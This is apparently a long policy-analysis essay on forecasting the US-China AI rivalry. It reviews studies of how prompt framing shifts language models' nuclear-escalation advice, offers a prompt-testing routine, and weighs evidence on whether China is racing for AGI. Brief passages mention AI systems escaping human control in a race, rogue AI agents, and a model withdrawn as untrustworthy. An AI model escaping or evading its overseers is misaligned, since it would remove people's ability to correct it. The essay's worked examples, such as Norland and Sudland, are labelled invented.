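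The table shows how often five of the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The two columns for countries combine results from prompts with and without extra sentences.

| Model | No extra sentences | Both sentences | Advising the United States | Advising North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.75% | 24.01% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.85% | 24.95% | 12.6% | 55.0% |
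| GPT-5.2 | 12.82% | 17.01% | 9.8% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.24% | 13.20% | 9.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.56% | 10.65% | 8.2% | 13.8% |

The extra sentences significantly raised the rate for DeepSeek, GLM and GPT, but not for Claude. This is not strictly a framing effect, because the sentences add facts. A threat to a state's survival is a reason to consider drastic action, and mentioning a strike may make that option easier to choose. The sentences always appeared together, so the study can't show which one mattered.

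Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all eight models, 9.6% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when advising the United States, compared with 31.1% when advising North Korea in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes took them into account. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The 31.1% figure describes the models' advice and is not a forecast of what North Korea will do.

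The recommendations also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For DeepSeek, 42% of these prompts produced a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once could have received either.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models take more risks when they face a loss, as people often do. In a border dispute, five models could negotiate for a guaranteed 0.5 points of territory, match the rival's move for a 50% chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25% chance of 2 points. All three options had an expected value of 0.5 points. The models chose to match the rival 32.5% of the time when the text described a possible gain and 74.8% when it described a threatened loss. In a maritime crisis the figure rose from 45.4% to 75.0%, but in a trade dispute it fell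 slightly. Across these three scenarios, the models escalated only once.

The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the problem in purely mathematical form, and he concluded that the bias comes from the language. Two things weaken the evidence for this. In the published working of one model, o3, an outcome's value rises in direct proportion to the points, which by itself makes the three options equally good. The gain and loss stories also describe different situations. The model's reasoning refers to securing additional territory in the gain story and to restoring sovereignty after an incursion in the loss story, and a government might reasonably accept more risk to repel an incursion.

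*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) has a cleaner design, which changes only the wording of the odds and keeps the scenario, the decision and the odds themselves the same. An analyst could copy this by telling a model that a ceasefire has a 60% chance of holding, then telling it in a new conversation that the ceasefire has a 40% chance of collapsing.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports games in which eight models played six roles, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland, in a dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, escalatory moves made up 10.7% of all moves with the basic prompt, 28.6% with a prompt that emphasised possible American coercion, and 10.9% with a prompt about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

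The study also included games in Danish and Chinese, but most of these came from a stand-in program, and Adl and Williams could not confirm from their records that any had used a real model. They therefore no longer treat the differences between languages as evidence that language changes behaviour. In the English sample, 317 of the 2,572 games also seem to have come from a stand-in, so those figures need checking too.

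### Forecasts of real events

These crisis experiments are relevant to anyone who asks a model for advice. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts, because a model's advice, like a person's, may change while its forecasts stay the same. The stance tests measure opinions, so they can't show whether a forecast is accurate.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models' forecasts of real events using 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six subjects. Without access to news, the models were right 84–88% of the time on geopolitics but only 40–56% on finance. Base rates could explain some of this difference. If the answer to 21 of the 25 geopolitical questions was "no", a model that always answered "no" would also have been right 84% of the time.

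Adding up to ten news extracts to each question raised average accuracy from 47% to 59% in finance, but lowered it from 68% to 58% in technology and from 85% to 80% in geopolitics. The fall in geopolitics amounts to little more than one question per model, so it could be due to chance. When asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, the model correctly answered no without news, but answered yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. News can bring a dominant story into a forecast, but it also brings new information, so the experiment does not measure a framing effect.

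The accuracy figures are safer to use than the study's Brier scores. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions, yet its Brier score was 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. This may be because the models gave their confidence in their answer, while the scoring required the probability of "yes". If a model is 85% confident in "no" and is right, its score should be 0.15² = 0.02, but reading the 85% as the chance of "yes" gives 0.72. The published examples seem to use the number in both ways.

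None of these studies gives models different stories about a rivalry and scores their forecasts. The experiment proposed for people, with one dossier and three opening paragraphs, would work well with models. The events would have to occur after the models' training data ends, and any search tool would need a strict date limit. Karkar and Chopra had to remove articles published after their questions were written. Repeating the questions would quickly show whether a story changes the forecasts, but judging whether it makes them less accurate would take as many separate events as it does with people.

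### Refusals and outdated models

Refusals can distort all of these rates. Seed 2.0 Lite, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was neutral or declined to take a side in 57.7% of its answers about US-China tensions. Guey and colleagues scored these answers as zero, which gave the model a stance of −0.72. Without them, its stance is −1.70. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 59% of prompts that described the user, and it failed more often when the user was conservative, so they left it out of that comparison. Payne left out a newer Gemini model because it often declined to make military decisions. These exclusions limit the results to models that did answer.

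These results also go out of date quickly. Payne tested GPT-4o and Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, but OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. A model family's general tendencies may change too. Payne called two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 the most hawkish models in his military scenarios, while a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was the least escalatory in the Greenland games. The tasks differed, so this does not prove that Claude changed, but an analyst should not assume that a published result applies to the model they are using.

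### A test routine for analysts

Telling a model to ignore the frame is not enough. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), instructions, step-by-step reasoning and direct adjustment of a model's internal signals give only partial protection. It is safer to measure the effect on the actual question, using a new conversation for every run:

1. Swap the countries' names throughout the prompt and leave everything else alone.
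2. Reverse the proposition, for example from "will sign" to "will not sign".
3. Ask in another language, preferably the rival's, and have someone check the translation.
4. Remove every sentence that states the frame but adds no facts.
5. Report the spread of the answers as well as the average.

Suppose an analyst in Norland asks an AI model whether Sudland will sign a treaty in 2027 limiting its navy, and runs each version of the question 20 times. The results in this example are invented.

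| Version of the prompt | Average chance of a signature |
|---|---|
| Says that Sudland is determined to control the strait | 14% |
| Leaves that sentence out | 24% |
| Leaves it out and asks whether Sudland will not sign | 32% (the model gave "not sign" 68%) |
| Leaves it out and asks in Sudland's language | 30% |
| Leaves it out and swaps the two countries' names | 41% |

The sentence about the strait lowers the forecast by ten points. Without it, the original and reversed questions give 24% and 32%. Averaging them to remove the effect of reversal gives 28%, with each wording shifting the answer four points from that average. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is about six points. The effects of the frame and the reversal are therefore probably real, but the six-point difference between languages could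 be due to chance.

The swapped version is a forecast about Norland, so it does not belong in the average. The 17-point difference still needs a reason, such as a better record of signing treaties. If the analyst can't find a reason, the model is probably relying on a story about Sudland.

The analyst could then report a forecast of "about 28%, between 24% and 32% depending on the wording, and 14% if the prompt includes the story about the strait". The analyst should also report the exact model version, the date, and the numbers of runs and refusals. Twenty consistent answers can all be wrong, so the analyst should compare the 28% with a base rate now and score it at the end of 2027.

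## Testing the AI race frame against China's conduct

The race frame gained influence in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular among US policymakers: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI action plan and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

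The frame combines four claims:

1. Two states, the United States and China, are the players.
2. Both are trying to build AGI.
3. Whoever builds it first gains lasting dominance.
4. If one side holds back, the other benefits.

Some forecasts, such as that Beijing will put everything else aside to overtake the United States, require all four claims to be true. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. They aren't independent, since a government that expects lasting dominance has more reason to want AGI. But the combined chance still can't exceed that of the least likely claim.

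In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the rivalry isn't a race and that racing isn't worthwhile. The first claim matters more for forecasting, because states have often run races that did them no good.

### Two countries, but more than two players

Computing power figures are the best support for treating AI as a contest between two countries. Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, reports that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, leaving about 20% for everyone else. JPMorganChase's analysts call AI "fundamentally a two-country race" and expect companies' success to depend increasingly on how their countries fare.

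Governments can also overrule companies. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026).

However, the competitors in a contest between two countries may not be their governments. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different years and the first excludes military research, but private investment was more than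 30 times as large. A forecaster who treats the United States as one player will therefore tend to be wrong when the companies and the White House want different things.

### The case for lasting dominance

The best-known defence of the frame is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it and similar writings to reconstruct the argument in three steps. First, AI becomes able to do AI research, so the leader's progress accelerates and its lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, or missile defences that make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Finally, the leader uses this military advantage, or threatens to use it, to shut down all other AI programmes.

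Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only a few months could be decisive. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its Chinese rival when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the American company has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed. The rival's research then speeds up too, and it remains three months behind in calendar time. The advantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses those three months to stop its rival, or if research keeps accelerating so that the gap in ability grows.

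Kahl mainly objects that the race has no single finish line. One country could have the best models while the other leads in robots or in the standards the rest of the world adopts. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" world in which each power is ahead in different areas. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that competitors copy advances, and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. They themselves worry most that a race leaves less time for safety research, causing both countries to lose control of the AI they build.

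These objections make lasting dominance seem less likely, but they don't rule it out. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the frame's leading critics, accepts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that AI might at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. We can't test the claim until someone has an AI system that powerful. But Beijing's conduct depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

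### How much restraint would cost

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead. He thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous because those projects would take risks with safety and, even if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily.

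The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. If American companies are six months ahead and slow to three-quarters of their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and lasts two years. A three-month lead would last one year.

The Asia Society and *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, published in The Cipher Brief, both put the US lead over China at two to three months, down from a year or more. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disagrees. In her December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she says the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, shows that China is nowhere close to catching up.

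The calculation also assumes that the Chinese pace does not depend on the American one. US officials and companies want to stop "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. If Chinese companies benefit from distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too. If they fell to 90% of their former pace, the six-month lead would last 40 months instead of 24.

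Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Without one, people can use "get ahead first" to justify postponing restraint forever. Aschenbrenner had argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and that some restraint helps both sides anyway. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

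### What Beijing is trying to do

The claim that China is trying to build AGI is easier to test, because it has implications we can already check. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for the race, so he was making a forecast, not describing 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

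China's main policy on using AI is the AI Plus plan of August 2025. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article, says the plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what these percentages measure, so a forecast of whether China will meet them would need its own definition. But they are targets for how widely people use AI, which a country could meet with models well behind the best. DT Next's *Smart supremacy*, an opinion article from Shanghai, claims that most Chinese policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon and treat AI as infrastructure.

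Official wording is a weak guide to priorities. Qian warns that foreigners often mistake ambitions in central policy documents for achievements. The same caution applies to the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). Five-year plans list so many goals that a phrase about AGI would be fairly likely whether or not Beijing was racing. The phrase would be stronger evidence of racing if Beijing then committed money and chips to AGI.

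So far the chips do not seem to have followed. If five companies shared China's 10% of the world's computing power equally, each would have 2%. A government that thought first place would decide everything would have a strong reason to combine them. Instead, according to American Affairs, Beijing, the provinces and the cities divide the work of AI policy among themselves. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. (Two of the three also wrote an earlier paper against racing, so the two papers are not independent assessments.)

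Spending is harder to interpret. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Chinese developers therefore seem to have fewer resources, but a poorly funded competitor may still be racing. A fair national comparison would also have to add up central, provincial, municipal and company budgets.

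China may have another motive for wanting strong AI quickly. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested in September 2026 that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered for more than a century as a result, and is determined not to repeat the mistake (The Straits Times, *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*). A country with this motive would invest heavily and resent any attempt to block it, as a racing country would, but it could be satisfied with second place.

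### The evidence that China is competing for AGI

Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. DeepSeek has long described its mission in similar terms. Americans are therefore not the only ones who talk about building AGI, though these companies' statements do not show that the Chinese government shares the aim.

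The companies are also capable. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even passed the rest of the world. That now looks too generous. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, trailed its American competitors on benchmarks, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Minval Politika cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are only a few months behind.

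Open-weight releases show that Chinese companies can compete, but they fit badly with the idea of a race for lasting dominance because, for now, they help others catch up, including American rivals, who can study the models. A company might still give away today's model and plan to keep AGI to itself.

Many critics of the race frame have replaced it with another simple story, in which America races to invent AI while China races to use it. An essay in Foreign Affairs in November 2026, which Minval republished in Russian, disputes this. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, reports described hospitals and local governments rushing to install its models. Analysts later found that the adoption was shallow, often on stand-alone machines not connected to an institution's other software. Small hospitals lacked the data systems to use the models, and many rural ones still kept paper records. American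 companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expressed a similar view in an interview with The Wire China, saying that the United States is better at spreading important technologies.

Some of the essay's evidence is old. Its ranking of countries by cloud services dates from 2022, and its figures on joint research by universities and companies end in 2019. Even if the essay is right, it concerns China's results and not its aims, since a government can want wide adoption and fail to get it. The essay therefore weakens forecasts that China will lead in using AI, but it doesn't make a Chinese race for AGI any more likely.

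### Scoring "AI 2027"

Forecasts with dates are a stricter test. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), note that it predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing one. In the scenario, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts nationalising research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a single group led by a fictional company called DeepCent. China builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station, and the group uses almost half of the country's AI computing power.

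| Statement in the scenario | Evidence by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation of AI research begins in mid-2026 | Separate companies still release competing models | No public sign of it |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power serves one group | No visible pooling | No public sign of it |
| The best researchers merge within about a year | The date is mid-2027 | Too early to score |
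| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Kahl puts it at around 10% | Close |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Estimates run from two months to "months" | Roughly right |

Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu have all continued to develop their own models. Zhipu is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where its shares rose by as much as 48% in June 2026 after it released a new model. In December, Qian still described Chinese companies as having little incentive to exchange data with each other, whereas in the scenario the government makes them share their discoveries from the start.

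The scenario predicted capabilities well but has so far predicted the Chinese government's actions badly. One would expect this from forecasters who understood the technology but relied on the race frame to predict Beijing's choices. But this is only one scenario, and its statements about nationalisation and pooling describe a single decision, so they count as one miss. Beijing could also have begun something in secret.

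We can't calculate a Brier score either, because the scenario doesn't give a probability for each event. A reader who took it as a 70% forecast that nationalisation would visibly begin by the end of 2026 is on course to score 0.49, compared with 0.01 for a reader who took it as a 10% forecast. A detailed story makes readers more inclined to choose the higher probability, for the same reason that adding a cause to a question does.

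### Chip sales as a test of both countries

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that the US government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. If it believed that being first would bring lasting dominance, it should have kept its best chips away from China.

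Kahl explains that the decision to allow chip sales reflected a belief that "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and keep China using American technology, without endangering the American lead. Defenders of the frame can say that a racing government might reason that way. But they would have to say that a ban on sales also fits the frame, and if both decisions fit, neither is evidence of whether Washington is racing.

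US policy then changed direction on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had used remote access to run hardware they could not import. Suppose a forecaster who trusted the race frame had given a 10% chance to the H200 decision and a 90% chance to the November rule. The average Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% both times. Two questions can't settle much, but they do show that a forecaster needed to know about Nvidia's revenue and the politics of the moment as well as the rivalry.

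In the summer of 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They cited security concerns and presumably also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government racing for AGI with a tenth of the world's computing power should want every good chip it can get, so the officials' stance suggests that they were willing to accept slower progress for the sake of independence. A defender of the race frame could reply that independence is the better strategy in a long race, and China's opposition to the November 2026 rule shows that it still values access to American chips.

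### What the Trump–Xi talks add

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced that they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This was a new name for AI in general, so it does not prove that China now aims at superintelligence.

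Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the Chinese account, which was broader, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

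The new chip rule took effect on the same day. A Reuters analysis, carried by HeadTopics as *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, found that the three meetings had produced few concrete gains for the United States. It also noted that Beijing's account of the third meeting did not mention chip controls.

None of this helps much in telling the explanations apart. Two governments would find it easy to endorse human control if they were not racing, and they might also do so if they were, to avoid an accident. An agreement that required a concession, such as letting inspectors see how each side trains its largest models, would be better evidence. A more modest question is whether the two governments will publish a joint procedure for reporting AI accidents by 31 December 2027.

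### Weighing the evidence on China's aims

The table combines the main evidence, using the same method as for Sudland's conciliatory moves. The probabilities are illustrative judgments, and readers can replace them with their own. "Racing" means that the Chinese government's main goal in AI is to reach AGI before the United States.

| Evidence | Probability if Beijing is racing | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
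|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus sets targets for the use of AI | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| No visible pooling of companies or chips by December 2026 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Officials discourage purchases of the H20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| A leading company makes AGI its main objective | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Xi calls for human control of AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The ratios multiply to about 0.35. Someone who was 80% sure that Beijing was racing should fall to 58%, and someone who started at 50% should fall to 26%. The conduct in the first and second rows may both follow from one decision to concentrate on adoption. Leaving out the first row, to avoid counting that decision twice, puts the person who started at 80% at 64%.

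The most important number is the 0.5 for pooling. An analyst who thinks a racing China would probably hide its efforts might raise it to 0.8, and would then move from 80% to 69%. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a country could conceal a programme that used half of its AI chips. Satellite images, electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers all provide evidence about that, and are easier to investigate than Xi's intentions.

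### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, provide a striking example of evidence that fits every story. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia H800s, chips with reduced performance that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Liu and Widder summarise the dominant view of the chip in each group:

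| Country | Officials or state media | Internet users |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price (on Reddit) |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software (on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site) |

American officials concluded from DeepSeek's model that export controls needed to be tighter, while Chinese state media said controls could not stop China and only forced it to innovate. Both treated the model as news about a contest between nations, but many engineers and investors did not. The engineers who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The investors were reacting to a one-day fall of nearly $600 billion in Nvidia's market value.

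The American official reading of DeepSeek's success is that the controls leaked and should be stricter. This reading is hard to refute, because had DeepSeek failed, officials could have said that the controls worked and should stay. Anyone who would support the controls in both cases has learned nothing from R1 about whether they work. The same is true of Chinese commentators who would have blamed a failure on the American blockade and called for more self-reliance.

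The comparison covers one model and a few months of discussion, and giving each group a single label hides a lot of disagreement. People who post about AI on Reddit and Zhihu are also unlikely to represent the public. The comparison does show that the race frame was optional, since people discussing the same chip found other things to say about it.

### Whether the frame can make itself true

Liu and Widder also argue that officials use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that a race is under way. One of their examples is R1, which seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. That might have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more urgent.

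Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to China, arguing that even if it is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the frame takes hold in Washington. Whether this could happen depends on how each government ranks the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view of those who favour racing. It has the same ranking of outcomes that made building ships the better choice for both Norland and Sudland. A government with these preferences would race even if it had never heard the story, so the story can't be what makes it race.

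The argument works if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, for example because a rushed system might escape control. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. If a government thinks the chance that its rival is racing is p, its expected results are

racing = 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p

holding back = 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 3p

Racing is the better choice for Beijing if it puts the chance of an American race above 50%. At 30%, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. If American speeches and chip rules raise Beijing's estimate to 70%, holding back is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3. Beijing would then start to race, and Washington would think it had been right about Beijing all along.

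The frame could also lead to conflict even if China is not racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a large American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out, and cites a warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese commentators see American policy this way. When Amodei proposed slowing down, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But a hostile article doesn't show that China changed its policy. The American frame also can't explain all of China's ambition, since Beijing published a plan in 2017, years before ChatGPT, to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

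To establish that the race frame is making itself true, researchers would need to show that China changed its conduct after American moves and not before them. They would also need to show that Chinese officials cited America's racing as a reason, preferably in documents not meant for foreigners, and that the change was larger than the technology alone would explain. Amodei believes that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026. If he is right, faster progress would give both governments a reason to spend more even if neither saw the other as a rival.

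Comparing restricted with unrestricted technologies would help with this last problem. Suppose Chinese state funding for advanced chips rises from 10 to 16 billion yuan in the two years after a new American control, while funding for AI software, which the control does not affect, rises from 10 to 13 billion. If the two would otherwise have grown equally, the control accounts for about 3 billion of the increase in chip funding, and general enthusiasm for AI accounts for the other 3 billion.

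Even this would show only that American pressure makes China want its own chips. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a broad drive for self-reliance in AI, in which limited access to advanced chips is still a weakness. A country can want independence from a hostile supplier without wanting to reach AGI first. If Beijing ordered leading companies to pool their chips for AGI and cited the November 2026 rule as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that the race frame is self-fulfilling. Anyone who expects it to be should put a probability on such an order by the end of 2027, and lower their confidence if none comes.

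## Finding the actors and incentives the AI race frame leaves out

Beijing could order Chinese companies to pool their chips, but American companies mostly decide for themselves which AI models to build and when to release them. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states can signal restraint, the actors in the United States with the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI currently seem to be companies. In the race frame, these companies count as members of a national team. To forecast what one of them will do, an analyst also has to find the omitted actors, which are the people, firms, agencies and states that affect the outcome but have no place in the frame.

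### Starting from one decision

Asking who matters in AI produces an endless list. It is easier to take one decision by one frontier developer, such as whether to release its next flagship model in March, and ask five questions about it:

1. Who can reward the developer for it?
2. Who can fund it?
3. Who can supply what it requires?
4. Who can delay it?
5. Who can forbid it?

The analyst writes one documented act beside each name, because people usually give up more to act than to make a statement. Next, someone who believes the frame and hasn't seen the act should write down what a forecaster would have expected from the frame alone. If the analyst does this instead, they may write a foolish forecast that is easy to beat. Finally, the analyst estimates how much the forecast would change if the actor did not exist. Sudland's shipyard owners belong on the list if they could delay the frigates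 by a year, but not if ministers could easily buy the ships abroad.

A ready-made list of actors can help. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can automate policy analysis, includes a simulation of 13 actors around the American chip export controls of 2022. They include the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, AI developers in both countries, Chinese chip factories, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the foreign makers of chipmaking tools, the EU and India. In the simulation, political actors wanted to expand the controls, while companies on both sides wanted to adjust them. The Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they justified its drive for self-reliance.

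The simulated actors formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members. But language models played all the parts and may have repeated the race story from their training data, so this is not evidence of how the real actors behave. The list of actors also leaves out investors, employees, outside evaluators and towns.

### The actors around a frontier developer

An American developer's closest competitors are usually other American developers. Amadori and colleagues quote the view that the only real race to AGI is the one among these companies. Alberto reported that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. President Trump refused, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who pictured the companies as a national team would have wrongly expected them to reject any slowdown that might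 help China.

Expressing support takes little effort. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk's statement of support was three words long. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic had just taken.

Competition for staff may explain some of this copying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in. A forecaster who considers only two countries would also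 overlook employees who leave, such as Jacob Coxon. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped make worries about AI safety mainstream.

Investors can push AI companies towards speed or caution. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although they should have fallen if speed were all that counted. One day's price is weak evidence, because other news moves shares too and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days. But investors are clearly important, since the company raised $81 billion from its listing, about 400 times the $200 million ceiling on the US defence awards that *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions.

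Customers tend to buy what works and costs little. In August 2026 American software developers and startups were resisting official efforts to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which they had built into their daily work. Technology executives argued that a ban would raise costs and make developers less productive (The Standard's *Algorithmic brinkmanship*). Someone using the race frame alone would have expected the developers and startups to choose American models, or at least to accept the restrictions.

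The companies that supply computing power also want to sell as much as they can. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and a trade body that represents Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, has opposed stricter ones, according to Transformer. Chinese developers had also been renting computing power from data centres abroad, whose owners were helping both sides of the supposed race. When Washington restricted these rentals in November 2026, Chinese AI shares slumped, Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground*.

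Outside evaluators cannot forbid anything, but their findings can embarrass a developer or give a regulator a reason to act. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see internal data and interview staff. METR then estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that cared only about staying ahead of China would have kept that information private.

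American authorities do not act as one player either. The president who rejected a slowdown also made an agreement in which several leading companies promised to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Florida's attorney general has been suing OpenAI since June 2026, and a Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn (Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*). A state official answers to voters who may care more about harm at home than about a lead over China.

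The same goes for towns, which can refuse planning permission for a data centre or put it to a vote. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban depended heavily on whether the alternative came with safety rules. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has instead blamed a coordinated Chinese propaganda effort for turning Americans against data centres (Transformer), an explanation that a believer in the race frame might well accept.

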